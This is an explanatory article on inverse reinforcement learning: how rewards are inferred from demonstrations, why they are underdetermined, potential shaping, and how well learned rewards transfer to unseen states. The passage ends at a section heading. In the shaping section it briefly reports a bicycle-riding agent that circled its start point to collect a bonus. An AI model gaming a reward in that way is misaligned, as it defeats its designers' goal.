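# Learning reward functions from expert demonstrations, and how they generalise to unseen states

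## What it means to learn a reward from an expert and reuse it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a high total of numerical rewards. Someone has to supply the reward function, the rule that assigns these rewards, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. In chess, the rule can simply give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is not easy to write a reward function for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. But people can do these tasks, and a camera or log file can record their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses these recordings, called demonstrations, to infer a reward function under which the recorded behaviour is a good way to act. A new agent can then train on the inferred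 reward.

The purpose of learning a reward, rather than copying the expert's actions directly, is to reuse it in new situations. An agent that copies an expert has little guidance in states the expert never visited, whereas an agent that has the expert's goal could, in theory, work out what to do there. It is much less clear how often learned rewards capture that goal accurately in unvisited states.

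### A corridor with a coin and a pit

In a simple example game, a player moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Square 1 has a pit and square 5 has a coin. The player starts on square 3, and each press of left or right moves the player one square. Standing on the coin is worth 1 point, standing in the pit is worth −1, and either ends the game. All other squares are worth 0.

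The corridor is a small Markov decision process, the standard model of making decisions step by step. The *state* s is the player's square and the *action* a is the button. The *dynamics* P(s′ | s, a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Here these probabilities are all 0 or 1, but on a slippery floor a press might work only 80% of the time. The reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each state and action, though in this game the reward depends only on the square. The *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *return* of one play is the discounted sum R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, so with γ = 0.9 a player who walks straight from square 3 to the coin gets 0.9² = 0.81.

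A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *value* V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and its *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, derive along with the rest of this machinery, ties them together:

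Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over the next states s′.

The best policy in the corridor is to press right everywhere, which makes square 4 worth 0.9, square 3 worth 0.81 and square 2 worth 0.729. The *advantage* of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Pressing left on square 3 has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 0.656, so its advantage is only about −0.15, because the player just takes a short detour. Pressing left on square 2 drops the player into the pit, so its advantage is about −1.63.

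Values, Q-values and advantages all depend on the dynamics as well as the reward. If the floor becomes slippery, the value of square 4 falls from 0.9 to about 0.88, but the reward for the coin is still 1.

### Three uses of the same recording

Suppose an expert plays this game a hundred times from square 3. Each time, the expert moves right on square 3 and again on square 4, so the recording contains no state-action pairs for squares 1 or 2.

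*Behavioural cloning* uses supervised learning to fit a policy that maps each state in the recording to the action the expert took there. On square 2, the cloned policy takes whatever action the fitted function extrapolates to.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward under which the expert's actions are good, given the environment's dynamics. Most algorithms repeatedly adjust the reward, improve a policy against it and compare the policy's behaviour with the expert's. Many rewards can explain the same actions, so each method also needs a rule for choosing among them.

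*Adversarial imitation* trains a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and turns its output into a reward for the agent. Training continues until the classifier can no longer tell the two apart. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) groups these methods with cloning, as ways to learn how an expert acts, and treats IRL separately, as an attempt to learn why. The distinction is less sharp than this grouping suggests, because the classifier outputs a number for each state and action, and some designers build the classifier so that they can extract a reusable reward from it afterwards.

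Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly after an expert has shown it some routes. A cloned policy might reproduce the expert's turn at one intersection but fail at an intersection the expert never reached. A reward learner might infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, preferences that apply to any road with a speed limit.

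### Why copies drift

Cloning becomes less reliable as the task gets longer, because the training data come from states the expert visited. One small error takes the cloned policy slightly off the expert's path, where the data are thinner and errors more likely, and the next error takes it further off. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls these problems covariate shift and compounding errors.

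Suppose the expert earns one point per step, and the cloned policy errs with probability 0.01 at each step, with no way to recover. The policy loses about half a point on average over 10 steps and about 37 points over 100 steps, roughly seventy times as much for a task ten times as long. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) credits Ross and Bagnell with the general result that the loss is of order εH² for an error rate ε and a task of H steps. If each mistake affected only the reward for its own step, the loss would be of order εH. For tasks without a fixed end, *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) derives a bound that grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This term is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

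*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm, cloning or otherwise, can avoid the H² factor in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that practitioners nevertheless often find cloning effective, and that plain cloning solves the benchmarks in common use at the time. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned anything beyond the expert's actions.

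### The case for the reward

Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. One of their arguments for learning a reward was that it is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy. The corridor's reward takes two numbers, one for the coin and one for the pit, however long the corridor is, while a table of actions needs an entry for every square. The difference is far larger in chess, where a table would need an entry for every position.

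The other part was portability. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) relays Russell's point that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the dynamics, can make a learned policy useless, because there is no straightforward way to revise it. The reward still applies after such a change, and if the new environment has extra states, the learner probably only has to extend the reward to cover them. *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018) quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

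Economists developed the same idea independently. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had been so high for so long, with so little variation, that researchers could not measure the effect of a lower tax directly from past data. Instead, they estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other rates. In machine learning, the largest published application is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust report that this improved overall route quality by 16 to 24%.

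The expert's *true* reward can be reused when the dynamics change, because a policy is the solution to a problem defined by a reward and some dynamics, so one can keep the reward and solve again. A *learned* reward is an estimate based on behaviour that depends on both the expert's goal and the dynamics the expert faced, and it may reflect some of both. Extending the reward to new states is also difficult, since a neural network fitted to demonstrations will output a number for every state, even when the demonstrations provide little evidence about it. Recent papers therefore qualify the claim that learned rewards transfer. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) says they can transfer "in principle", and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses the word "ideally". Whether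 they do transfer has to be measured.

### What "unseen" can mean

The answer depends on what has changed since the demonstrations.

The mildest case is *new states in the same environment*, such as the same corridor with the player starting on square 2. An expert who always walks right from square 3 shows only that the pit is no better than the coin, since both are two steps away. A learned reward of 1 for the coin and 0.95 for the pit fits every recorded press. But from square 2 the pit is one step away and the coin is three, so an agent that maximises this reward walks into the pit.

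*New levels from the same generator* come up mostly in games. A program might generate corridors of random length, with the coin and the pit at random ends. The expert plays some of the levels, and the test uses others.

With *changed dynamics*, the places and the goal stay the same but actions have different effects, for example because the floor becomes slippery or someone swaps the two buttons. Villin and colleagues mention a robotics lab that varies the mass or friction of the objects a robot handles.

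Reusing a learned reward is hardest in a *changed task*. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that acts for one person across a sequence of tasks and receives a demonstration each time its behaviour surprises that person. Only the preferences that the tasks share can carry over. For example, if a key replaces the coin as the prize, the preference for avoiding the pit still applies.

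The distinction between these cases depends partly on how the state is defined. Villin and colleagues test on mazes with randomly placed walls. Their state is just the agent's position, so a new set of walls counts as new dynamics. If the state were a picture of the whole maze, the same change would count as a new level full of new states.

### How a learned reward goes wrong, and how to measure it

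An *overfitted* reward fits the demonstrations through details unrelated to the goal, or gives no useful signal in states the demonstrations don't cover. For example, a reward might only subtract one point for each press of the left button. In the original corridor, an agent that maximises this reward presses right every time and collects the coin, as the expert did. If the coin and the pit are swapped, the agent still presses right and falls into the pit.

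Rawat and Rust give the general method for constructing such a reward, which sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it, log π(a | s). Many IRL methods assume an agent that also earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. When trained on this reward, such an agent reproduces the expert's action probabilities exactly, even under different dynamics where they make no sense. The reward is therefore equivalent to a cloned policy and transfers exactly as well as one.

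An *underfitted* reward is too coarse to express what the expert cares about, even in the training environment. Arora and Doshi describe a car merging onto a busy freeway, with a hand-written reward of +1 for actions that bring its speed closer to that of the nearest car in the traffic and −1 for actions that do the opposite. This reward leaves out keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind. A reward learned using only relative speed as input would leave it out too, however many good merges the learner saw.

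To put a number on either failure, one could compare the learned reward with the true one directly, but Arora and Doshi explain why that misleads. Rescaling a reward by a positive factor, or adding a constant to it, leaves the best policy as it was, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere can produce very different behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is not much better, since a single wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. They settle on the difference in value, with the true reward as the yardstick for both policies. This is the *regret*:

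regret = (true return of the best policy) − (true return of the policy that is best for the learned reward).

In the swapped corridor, the best policy earns 0.81 from square 3 and the agent with the left-button reward earns −0.81, so its regret is 1.62. In the original corridor, the same reward leads to zero regret. Researchers can compute regret only in experiments where they know the expert's true reward.

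The *retraining test* applies this idea to a finished reward. The experimenter freezes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it from scratch and scores that policy by the true reward. A new policy is needed because most IRL and adversarial methods produce a policy along the way, and that policy can perform well even when a new one could learn nothing from the final reward. A bad score in the training environment suggests an underfitted reward, although a reward that is flat away from the expert's path can also cause one, since a new policy strays from that path early in training. A good score there but a bad one elsewhere points to overfitting. The test also depends on the training algorithm, so a failed training run can look like a bad reward.

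Villin and colleagues ran a version of this test on small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 expert trajectories. For each of 1,000 unseen dynamics, they optimised a new policy for each learned reward but left the cloned policy unchanged. Rewards that IRL had learned under a single set of dynamics had a worst-case regret of 0.18, compared with a worst-case loss of 0.15 for the cloned policy. With a more uneven mix of training dynamics, the figures were 0.24 and 0.20, so the cloned policy did better both times. When the demonstrations came from ten evenly varied sets of dynamics instead of one, the regret of the learned reward fell to about 0.03.

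## Why demonstrations do not settle the reward

Many different rewards fit an expert's policy, even if that policy is known exactly in every state, and these rewards can lead to different behaviour in other environments. More demonstrations from the same environment would therefore not necessarily have helped the learned rewards in Villin and colleagues' test beat the cloned policy.

### What behaviour leaves open

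A reward of 0 everywhere makes all actions equally good, so it fits any expert's demonstrations. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives this as the extreme case of the problem and notes that any other constant reward would fit too.

Demonstrations also cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward, because the constant changes no decision. Adding c to the reward of every step raises the value of every state by the same amount, c/(1 − γ), or 10c at γ = 0.9. This holds only if the constant keeps accruing after the game ends. In the corridor game, a bonus of 1 for each step before the end would be worth 10 to a player who paces back and forth forever, far more than the coin is worth.

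Demonstrations don't reveal the *scale* of the reward if the expert always takes the best action. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a policy shows which action has the highest expected value but not how much higher it is than the others.

A noisy expert gives away more. Many IRL methods assume that the expert chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where the temperature λ sets how random the choices are. Under this assumption,

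Q(s, right) − Q(s, left) = λ log [π(right | s) / π(left | s)].

If the expert presses right 88% of the time, the log-odds are about 2 and the gap in Q-values is 2λ, where λ is the temperature. A learner can recover the scale of the rewards from this only if it knows λ, because an expert with twice the rewards and twice the temperature behaves identically. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect when people compare pairs of recorded plays. Comparisons with mistakes can determine the reward more precisely than perfect ones, since the frequency of mistakes shows how close two plays are in value. They warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

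Demonstrations do not constrain rewards in states that no policy reaches, and they constrain rewards only a little in states that the expert could have reached but avoided. If the coin is worth 1 and the empty squares 0, the pit could be worth −100, −1 or 0.95, but not 2, because an expert starting on square 3 would then have gone left. A noisy expert would sometimes stumble into the pit, so unlimited recordings of one would also contain evidence about squares 1 and 2.

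### Potential shaping

The ambiguity that causes the most trouble for reuse first came up as a problem in designing rewards by hand. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes two researchers who rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the bonus on each lap.

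Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. This is *potential shaping*. Over a play that passes through s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

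Potential-based shaping adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. In the discounted sum of these bonuses, the positive part of each one cancels against the negative part of the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on anything the agent does afterwards. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy in state s by Φ(s), so the ranking of policies stays the same. Without discounting, a cyclist who rides in a circle back to the starting state gets a total bonus of zero.

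The same result holds for single actions. Klassen starts from the Bellman equation for the best policy,

Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)],

with the maximum over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the expectation, gives

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. Shaping lowers the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action does not change.

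Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without assumptions about the dynamics, any other added term can change the best policy in some environment. Designers can use shaping to speed up learning without changing the best policy. If Φ is the value function of the best policy, every state in the shaped problem has value 0 and the agent only needs to compare immediate rewards. But an expert with the shaped reward acts just like an expert with the original one, so behaviour alone can't show which reward the expert has.

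### A shaped reward after the buttons change places

An agent in state A can press one of two buttons. The right button leads to state G and the left button to state D, and the agent then stays there forever, whatever it presses. The true reward is 1 for each step in G and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, the state values are V(G) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, V(A) = 0.9 × 10 = 9 and V(D) = 0. The expert presses right. Shaping the reward with these values as potentials, Φ = V, gives the following:

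| State and action | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| A, left | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 | −9 |
| G, either button | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| D, either button | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

The last column contains the advantages of the actions under the best policy. An agent trained on these advantages presses right in A, as the expert does.

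Suppose someone swaps the buttons, so that right leads to D and left leads to G. An agent trained on the frozen last column still presses right, because left carries a penalty of 9 and no later reward makes up for it. It ends up in D with a true return of 0. An agent trained on the state-only reward, which is 1 in G and 0 elsewhere, presses left and gets a true return of 9.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers a bonus that depends on the state where the agent actually arrives. If we recalculated the bonus after the swap, right would earn −9 and left would earn 0. The table instead assigns the bonus to the button, so it still reflects the old destinations. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) describe the general case in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to in training, the reward r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a))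 − Φ(s) is a shaped version of r only while T stays the same. They call the advantage a heavily "entangled" reward, and to avoid the problem they learn a reward that depends only on the state.

### The feasible set

The *feasible set* contains every reward consistent with the observed behaviour, given the dynamics and an assumption about how the expert chooses actions.

Cao and colleagues worked out this set for an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for random choices. The policy of such an expert satisfies

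λ log π(a | s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s),

where V is the expert's value function, including the bonus. Solving for the reward gives

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Enough demonstrations reveal π and P, but they contain no information about V. Cao and colleagues proved that, for any function V, this formula gives exactly one reward that makes π the expert's best policy. Setting V to 0 gives λ log π, the reward from the previous section that is equivalent to a cloned policy. The other rewards are shaped versions of it, with −V as the potential and the bonus averaged over possible next states.

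With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The expert's policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, which leaves n reward values undetermined. In Villin and colleagues' environments, which have 20 states and 5 actions, even perfect knowledge of a noisy expert's policy would leave 20 of the 100 reward values undetermined.

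The set of compatible rewards is larger for an expert who always takes the best action. Lazzati and Metelli (2026), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, write it with the same formula, but replace λ log π with 0 for the expert's action and with zero or any negative number for each other action. The learner can then choose how bad each rejected action was, as well as the value of each state.

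A deadline can remove the ambiguity without a second environment. Suppose the game lasts T steps, the reward is the same at every step, and the learner knows the payoff for the final state. On the last step, the expert considers only the immediate reward and the final payoff. One step earlier, the expert also considers the reward on the last step. Cao and colleagues show that these changes in behaviour over time can determine the reward up to a constant. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay put at the start and reach every state within d moves, a deadline of d + 1 steps is enough. The method fails on a board where every move goes between a black square and a white one. Adding c to the reward of every black square and subtracting c/γ from every white one changes the total by an amount that depends only on the starting colour and the number of steps, so the expert's choices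 stay the same.

### Harmless in training, unconstrained elsewhere

Skalse and colleagues studied rewards that may also depend on the next state s′, which adds another kind of ambiguity. Suppose pressing right on a slippery floor works 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the player in place. A reward of 1,000 for moving and −4,000 for slipping averages 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 4,000 = 0, so the expert would act as if both rewards were zero. Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution for changes to the rewards of possible next states that leave the average the same. They proved that a noisy expert's policy determines the reward up to S′-redistribution and potential shaping.

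*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, in a fixed environment, two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. If the learner has the right model of a noisy expert and unlimited data, every reward in the feasible set ranks all policies correctly in the training environment. If the expert is instead always optimal, and sometimes takes each of the best actions, the rewards in the feasible set share the same best policies but can rank the other policies differently. These differences could matter in practice because training often stops short of the best policy.

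The guarantee no longer holds when the dynamics change. If the floor becomes slightly more slippery and the button works 79% of the time, the average reward for pressing right in the example falls from 0 to 790 − 840 = −50. With larger numbers, the same small change could produce a penalty or bonus of any size. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, for any table of rewards for states and actions, the feasible set contains a reward whose averages match the table wherever the new dynamics differ from the old.

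Skalse and Abate measure this with a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1. It removes differences due to shaping, redistribution and scale, which avoids the problem with direct comparisons that Arora and Doshi described. A small distance guarantees low regret in the environment for which it is computed. If the dynamics of even a single state change, the feasible set contains pairs of rewards at the maximum distance of 1. Skalse and Abate also show that there is no general guarantee when the new agent discounts the future at a different rate from the expert.

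These worst-case results show that data from one environment cannot guarantee transfer, but not that a typical algorithm will return one of the bad rewards. The strongest result also depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. In practice, transfer depends heavily on how the algorithm selects a reward from the feasible set.

### Rules for choosing one reward

Lazzati and Metelli divide existing methods into three groups by the rule they use, and the corridor is enough to compare them. Suppose the learner knows that the coin is worth 1 and each empty square 0, but only that the pit's value p lies between −1 and 1. The new agent starts on square 2, where walking to the coin returns 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and stepping into the pit returns 0.9p.

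A *best-case* method picks any reward in the feasible set and trains the agent on it. It is called best-case because it works if that reward is the true one. If it picks a reward with p = 0.95, the agent steps into the pit.

A *worst-case* method chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Walking to the coin has a maximum regret of 0.17, which occurs when the pit is as good as the coin, while stepping into the pit has a maximum regret of 1.63. Lazzati and Metelli proposed this rule in an earlier paper but now say that it can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. It also needs limits on the rewards, because otherwise the maximum regret of every policy can be infinite.

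An *average* method weights the rewards in the set by a prior and minimises the expected regret. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy with the lowest expected regret is the best policy for the average reward. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the pit's average reward is 0 and the agent walks to the coin.

The result of an average method depends on the prior. A popular choice, which goes back to early work on Bayesian IRL, makes every reward with entries between −1 and 1 equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this prior favours some expert behaviours over others. In their example, which has two states and two actions, the agent can stay in the first state or leave for the second, where both actions keep it there but can have different rewards. If the prior favoured none of the four deterministic policies, each would be optimal for a quarter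 of the rewards, a volume of 4 out of 16. But when the agent hardly discounts the future, each policy that stays in the first state is optimal for a volume of only 8/3, or one sixth of the total. Staying is best only when its reward exceeds both rewards in the second state, because an agent that leaves can choose the higher one.

One could reply that this is a fact about the environment, not a bias. If goals were random, more experts would leave for the second state because it offers more choices. Lazzati and Metelli want a prior for cases where nothing is known about the goal, and they decide that it should treat all policies equally. Their prior limits the values and advantages that a reward produces instead of the reward itself. It therefore depends on the environment, and a prior that treats policies equally in the training environment may not do so in a new one.

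Under this prior, the average reward in the feasible set, or *centroid*, has a simple formula. For an expert who always takes the best action, it is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state, 0 for the other actions there, and 1/k for every action in unvisited states, where k is the number of actions. For an expert with the bonus for randomness, it is log π(a | s), up to scale and a constant, so averaging over all rewards consistent with this expert's behaviour gives the cloned policy in the form of a reward.

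In the A, G and D example, with a temperature of 1, the noisy expert's centroid is about 0 for pressing right in A, −9 for pressing left, and the same number for every button in G and D. After the swap, the agent presses right and lands in D, just as it did with the shaped reward. The other centroid does better if the expert also always pressed right in G. The new agent can then get a reward of 1 on every step in G, but only 1/2 in the unvisited state D. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing left in A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and pressing right is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the agent presses left and reaches G. It does so because it can repeat the expert's button presses there forever, but with a discount factor below 2/3 it would press right.

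Lazzati and Metelli saw similar behaviour in simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, where each arrow button moved the new agent in the opposite direction to the one it moved the expert. In the states the expert had visited, the agent tried to replay the expert's actions, much like a policy designed to match the expert's state-action frequencies as closely as possible. The simulations don't measure regret, because they compared the agent with this mimicking policy and not with a true reward. The method also works only when the states are few enough to list.

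### Settling the reward with an outside assumption

Economists usually deal with the free numbers by fixing them in advance. In Rust's model of when to replace a bus engine, for example, one action has a reward of zero in every state. Such an action is called an anchor, and it is often the option of doing nothing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this idea in a method called GenPQR. The user specifies a probability μ(a | s) for each action and a number g(s) for each state, and requires that

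Σ μ(a | s) R(s, a) = g(s), summed over the actions a.

Putting all the weight on one action makes it an anchor, an action whose reward is fixed in each state. Equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in each state sum to zero. Either way, the constraint supplies the one number per state that the noisy expert's behaviour does not determine.

GenPQR first fits a classifier that predicts the expert's action, which gives an estimate of log π. It then uses regression to estimate the Q-values that the policy μ would have if the reward were log π(a | s) − g(s). Finally, it subtracts the μ-weighted average of these Q-values in each state and adds g(s). If the assumptions hold, the result is the only reward that explains the expert and satisfies the constraint that its μ-weighted average in each state is g(s). The last two steps are unnecessary for comparing policies under the original dynamics and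 discount factor, because log π alone gives the right differences in value. The constraint matters when the dynamics or the discount factor changes.

The reward assumed for the anchor also has to be correct. In the A, G and D example, suppose the user takes left as the anchor. If they correctly specify its reward as 1 in G and 0 in A and D, GenPQR recovers the true reward, and the new agent presses left after the swap. If they instead follow the convention of setting the anchor's reward to 0 everywhere, GenPQR returns 9 for pressing right in A and 0 for everything else. This reward fits the expert's behaviour equally well, but a new agent that uses it goes to D.

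The experiments compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that requires a single anchor action and learns from the occasions when the expert takes it. The anchor was correct by construction. With 200 demonstrations and an anchor that the expert rarely used, the mean squared error of the recovered reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 demonstrations and a common anchor, the errors were closer, at 0.60 and 0.70.

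Another experiment replaced the anchor with data. Alongside 2,500 demonstrations without rewards, GenPQR received a separate sample of states and noisy reward measurements, without the actions that led to them. This sample was enough to estimate the average reward in each state under the expert's policy, which can serve as g(s). The error was 0.21 with 5,000 trajectories in this sample, compared with 0.44 with the anchor. These experiments scored the recovered rewards on new states in the same environment, and did not retrain an agent under changed dynamics.

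## Fitting a reward by making the demonstrations likely

Many IRL algorithms assume that the expert is noisy and choose the reward from the feasible set that makes the recorded behaviour most likely. This approach grew out of an earlier method that could match an expert's performance without finding the expert's reward.

### Matching the expert's features

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s). In the corridor game, one feature could be 1 on the coin and another could be 1 in the pit, with each 0 everywhere else. The true weights are then 1 and −1. The return of a policy π is w · μ(π), where the *feature expectations* μ(π) are the expected discounted totals of the features. With γ = 0.9, an expert who walks from square 3 to the coin has feature expectations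 of (0.81, 0).

A policy with the same feature expectations as the expert earns the same return whatever the weights are, so the learner doesn't need to know them. If their feature expectations are within distance ε of each other and the weight vector has length at most 1, their returns differ by at most ε.

The algorithm starts with a random policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the largest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. Once the margin is below ε, some random mixture of the policies on the list performs within ε of the expert. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of demonstrations this takes grows with the number of features, not with the number of states. They tested the algorithm on a grid of 16,384 squares where the reward depended only on which of 64 large blocks a square was in. It approached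 the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied actions.

In a driving simulator, one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learned policies reproduced every style. The learned weight on collisions was 0.23 when the driver tried to hit other cars and −0.08 when the driver avoided them. It was also slightly positive, at 0.01, when the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The theory guarantees nothing about these weights, and its guarantee on performance covers only the starting states and dynamics of the demonstrations. In the corridor, a policy that presses right on squares 3 and 4 but left on square 2 matches the expert's features perfectly, yet it leads into the pit when started on square 2.

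### A probability for every path

Many different mixtures of policies can match the same features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the probability distribution over paths that matches the expert's average features and is otherwise as spread out as possible, meaning that it has the highest entropy. If f is the vector of feature totals along a path, this distribution has the form

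P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(θ · f), summed over all paths.

The numbers θ come from the constraint that the features match. They act as reward weights, so θ · f is the total reward of the path. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Dividing by the sum Z, called the *partition function*, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

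Finding this distribution is equivalent to choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. The log-probability of a demonstrated path is θ · f − log Z, and the derivative of log Z with respect to θ is the average of f under the model. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is therefore

(expert's average features) − (model's average features).

If the expert reaches the coin more often than the model predicts, fitting increases the coin's weight. When the dynamics are deterministic and the reward is linear in the features, the likelihood has no local maxima below the global one. At the maximum, the model's expected feature counts match the expert's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

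### One gradient step in the corridor

Suppose the player starts on square 3 and presses exactly two buttons. With both weights at 0, the model gives each of the four possible plays a probability of 0.25. The expert always presses right twice, so the expert's average features are 1 for the coin and 0 for the pit, while the model's are 0.25 and 0.25. The gradient is the difference, (0.75, −0.25), and a step of size 1 makes these the new weights.

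| Presses | End of play | Probability before | New reward | exp(reward) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | coin | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.12 | 0.43 |
| right, left | square 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| left, right | square 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| left, left | pit | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.78 | 0.16 |

The new Z is 4.90. The next gradient is about (0.57, −0.16), so both weights keep moving in the same direction.

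The pit now has a negative reward, although the expert never went near it. The model predicted that a quarter of the plays would end there, but none did. This is evidence for a lower reward only because the model assumes the expert is noisy.

This expert never errs, so raising the coin's weight always makes the demonstrations a little more likely. The weight would grow without limit unless the designer stops training early or penalises large weights. Either choice sets the scale of the reward, which the demonstrations don't determine.

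### Adding up the paths

With 100 presses instead of two, the corridor has about 10³⁰ possible button sequences. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the end. For each square and number of remaining presses, they add up the exponentiated rewards of all continuations, using the sums already computed for one press fewer. These sums give the probability of each button on each square. A forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to every square, which is all they need to compute the gradient.

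Without a limit on path length, the sum of the path weights can be infinite even if every step has a negative reward. If each junction has three onward roads, each with a reward of −1, every extra step triples the number of paths but divides the weight of each by only about 2.7.

When the dynamics are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply the weight of each path by the probability of its transitions. This approximation assumes that the randomness has little effect on behaviour, and Rawat and Rust point out that it biases the model towards risk. Suppose one button gives a certain reward of 1, and another gives 3 or −3 with equal probability. The weights are e¹ ≈ 2.7 for the safe button and ½e³ + ½e⁻³ ≈ 10.1 for the gamble, so the model predicts that the expert will gamble 79% of the time, even though the gamble is worth 0 on average. A 2010 revision, *maximum causal entropy*, counts only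 the randomness in the expert's own choices, which lowers the prediction to 27%. The noisy expert in Cao and colleagues' formula follows this version.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described the road types, speeds, lanes and turns on a route. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted routes for the other 7,403 from their start and end points. The predicted route matched at least 90% of the actual route by distance in 53% of the test trips, compared with 43% for the fastest route and 47% for an earlier IRL method. A different destination makes each trip a slightly different task, so the learned preferences carried over to new tasks, though in the same city and with the same drivers.

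### Sampling the paths instead

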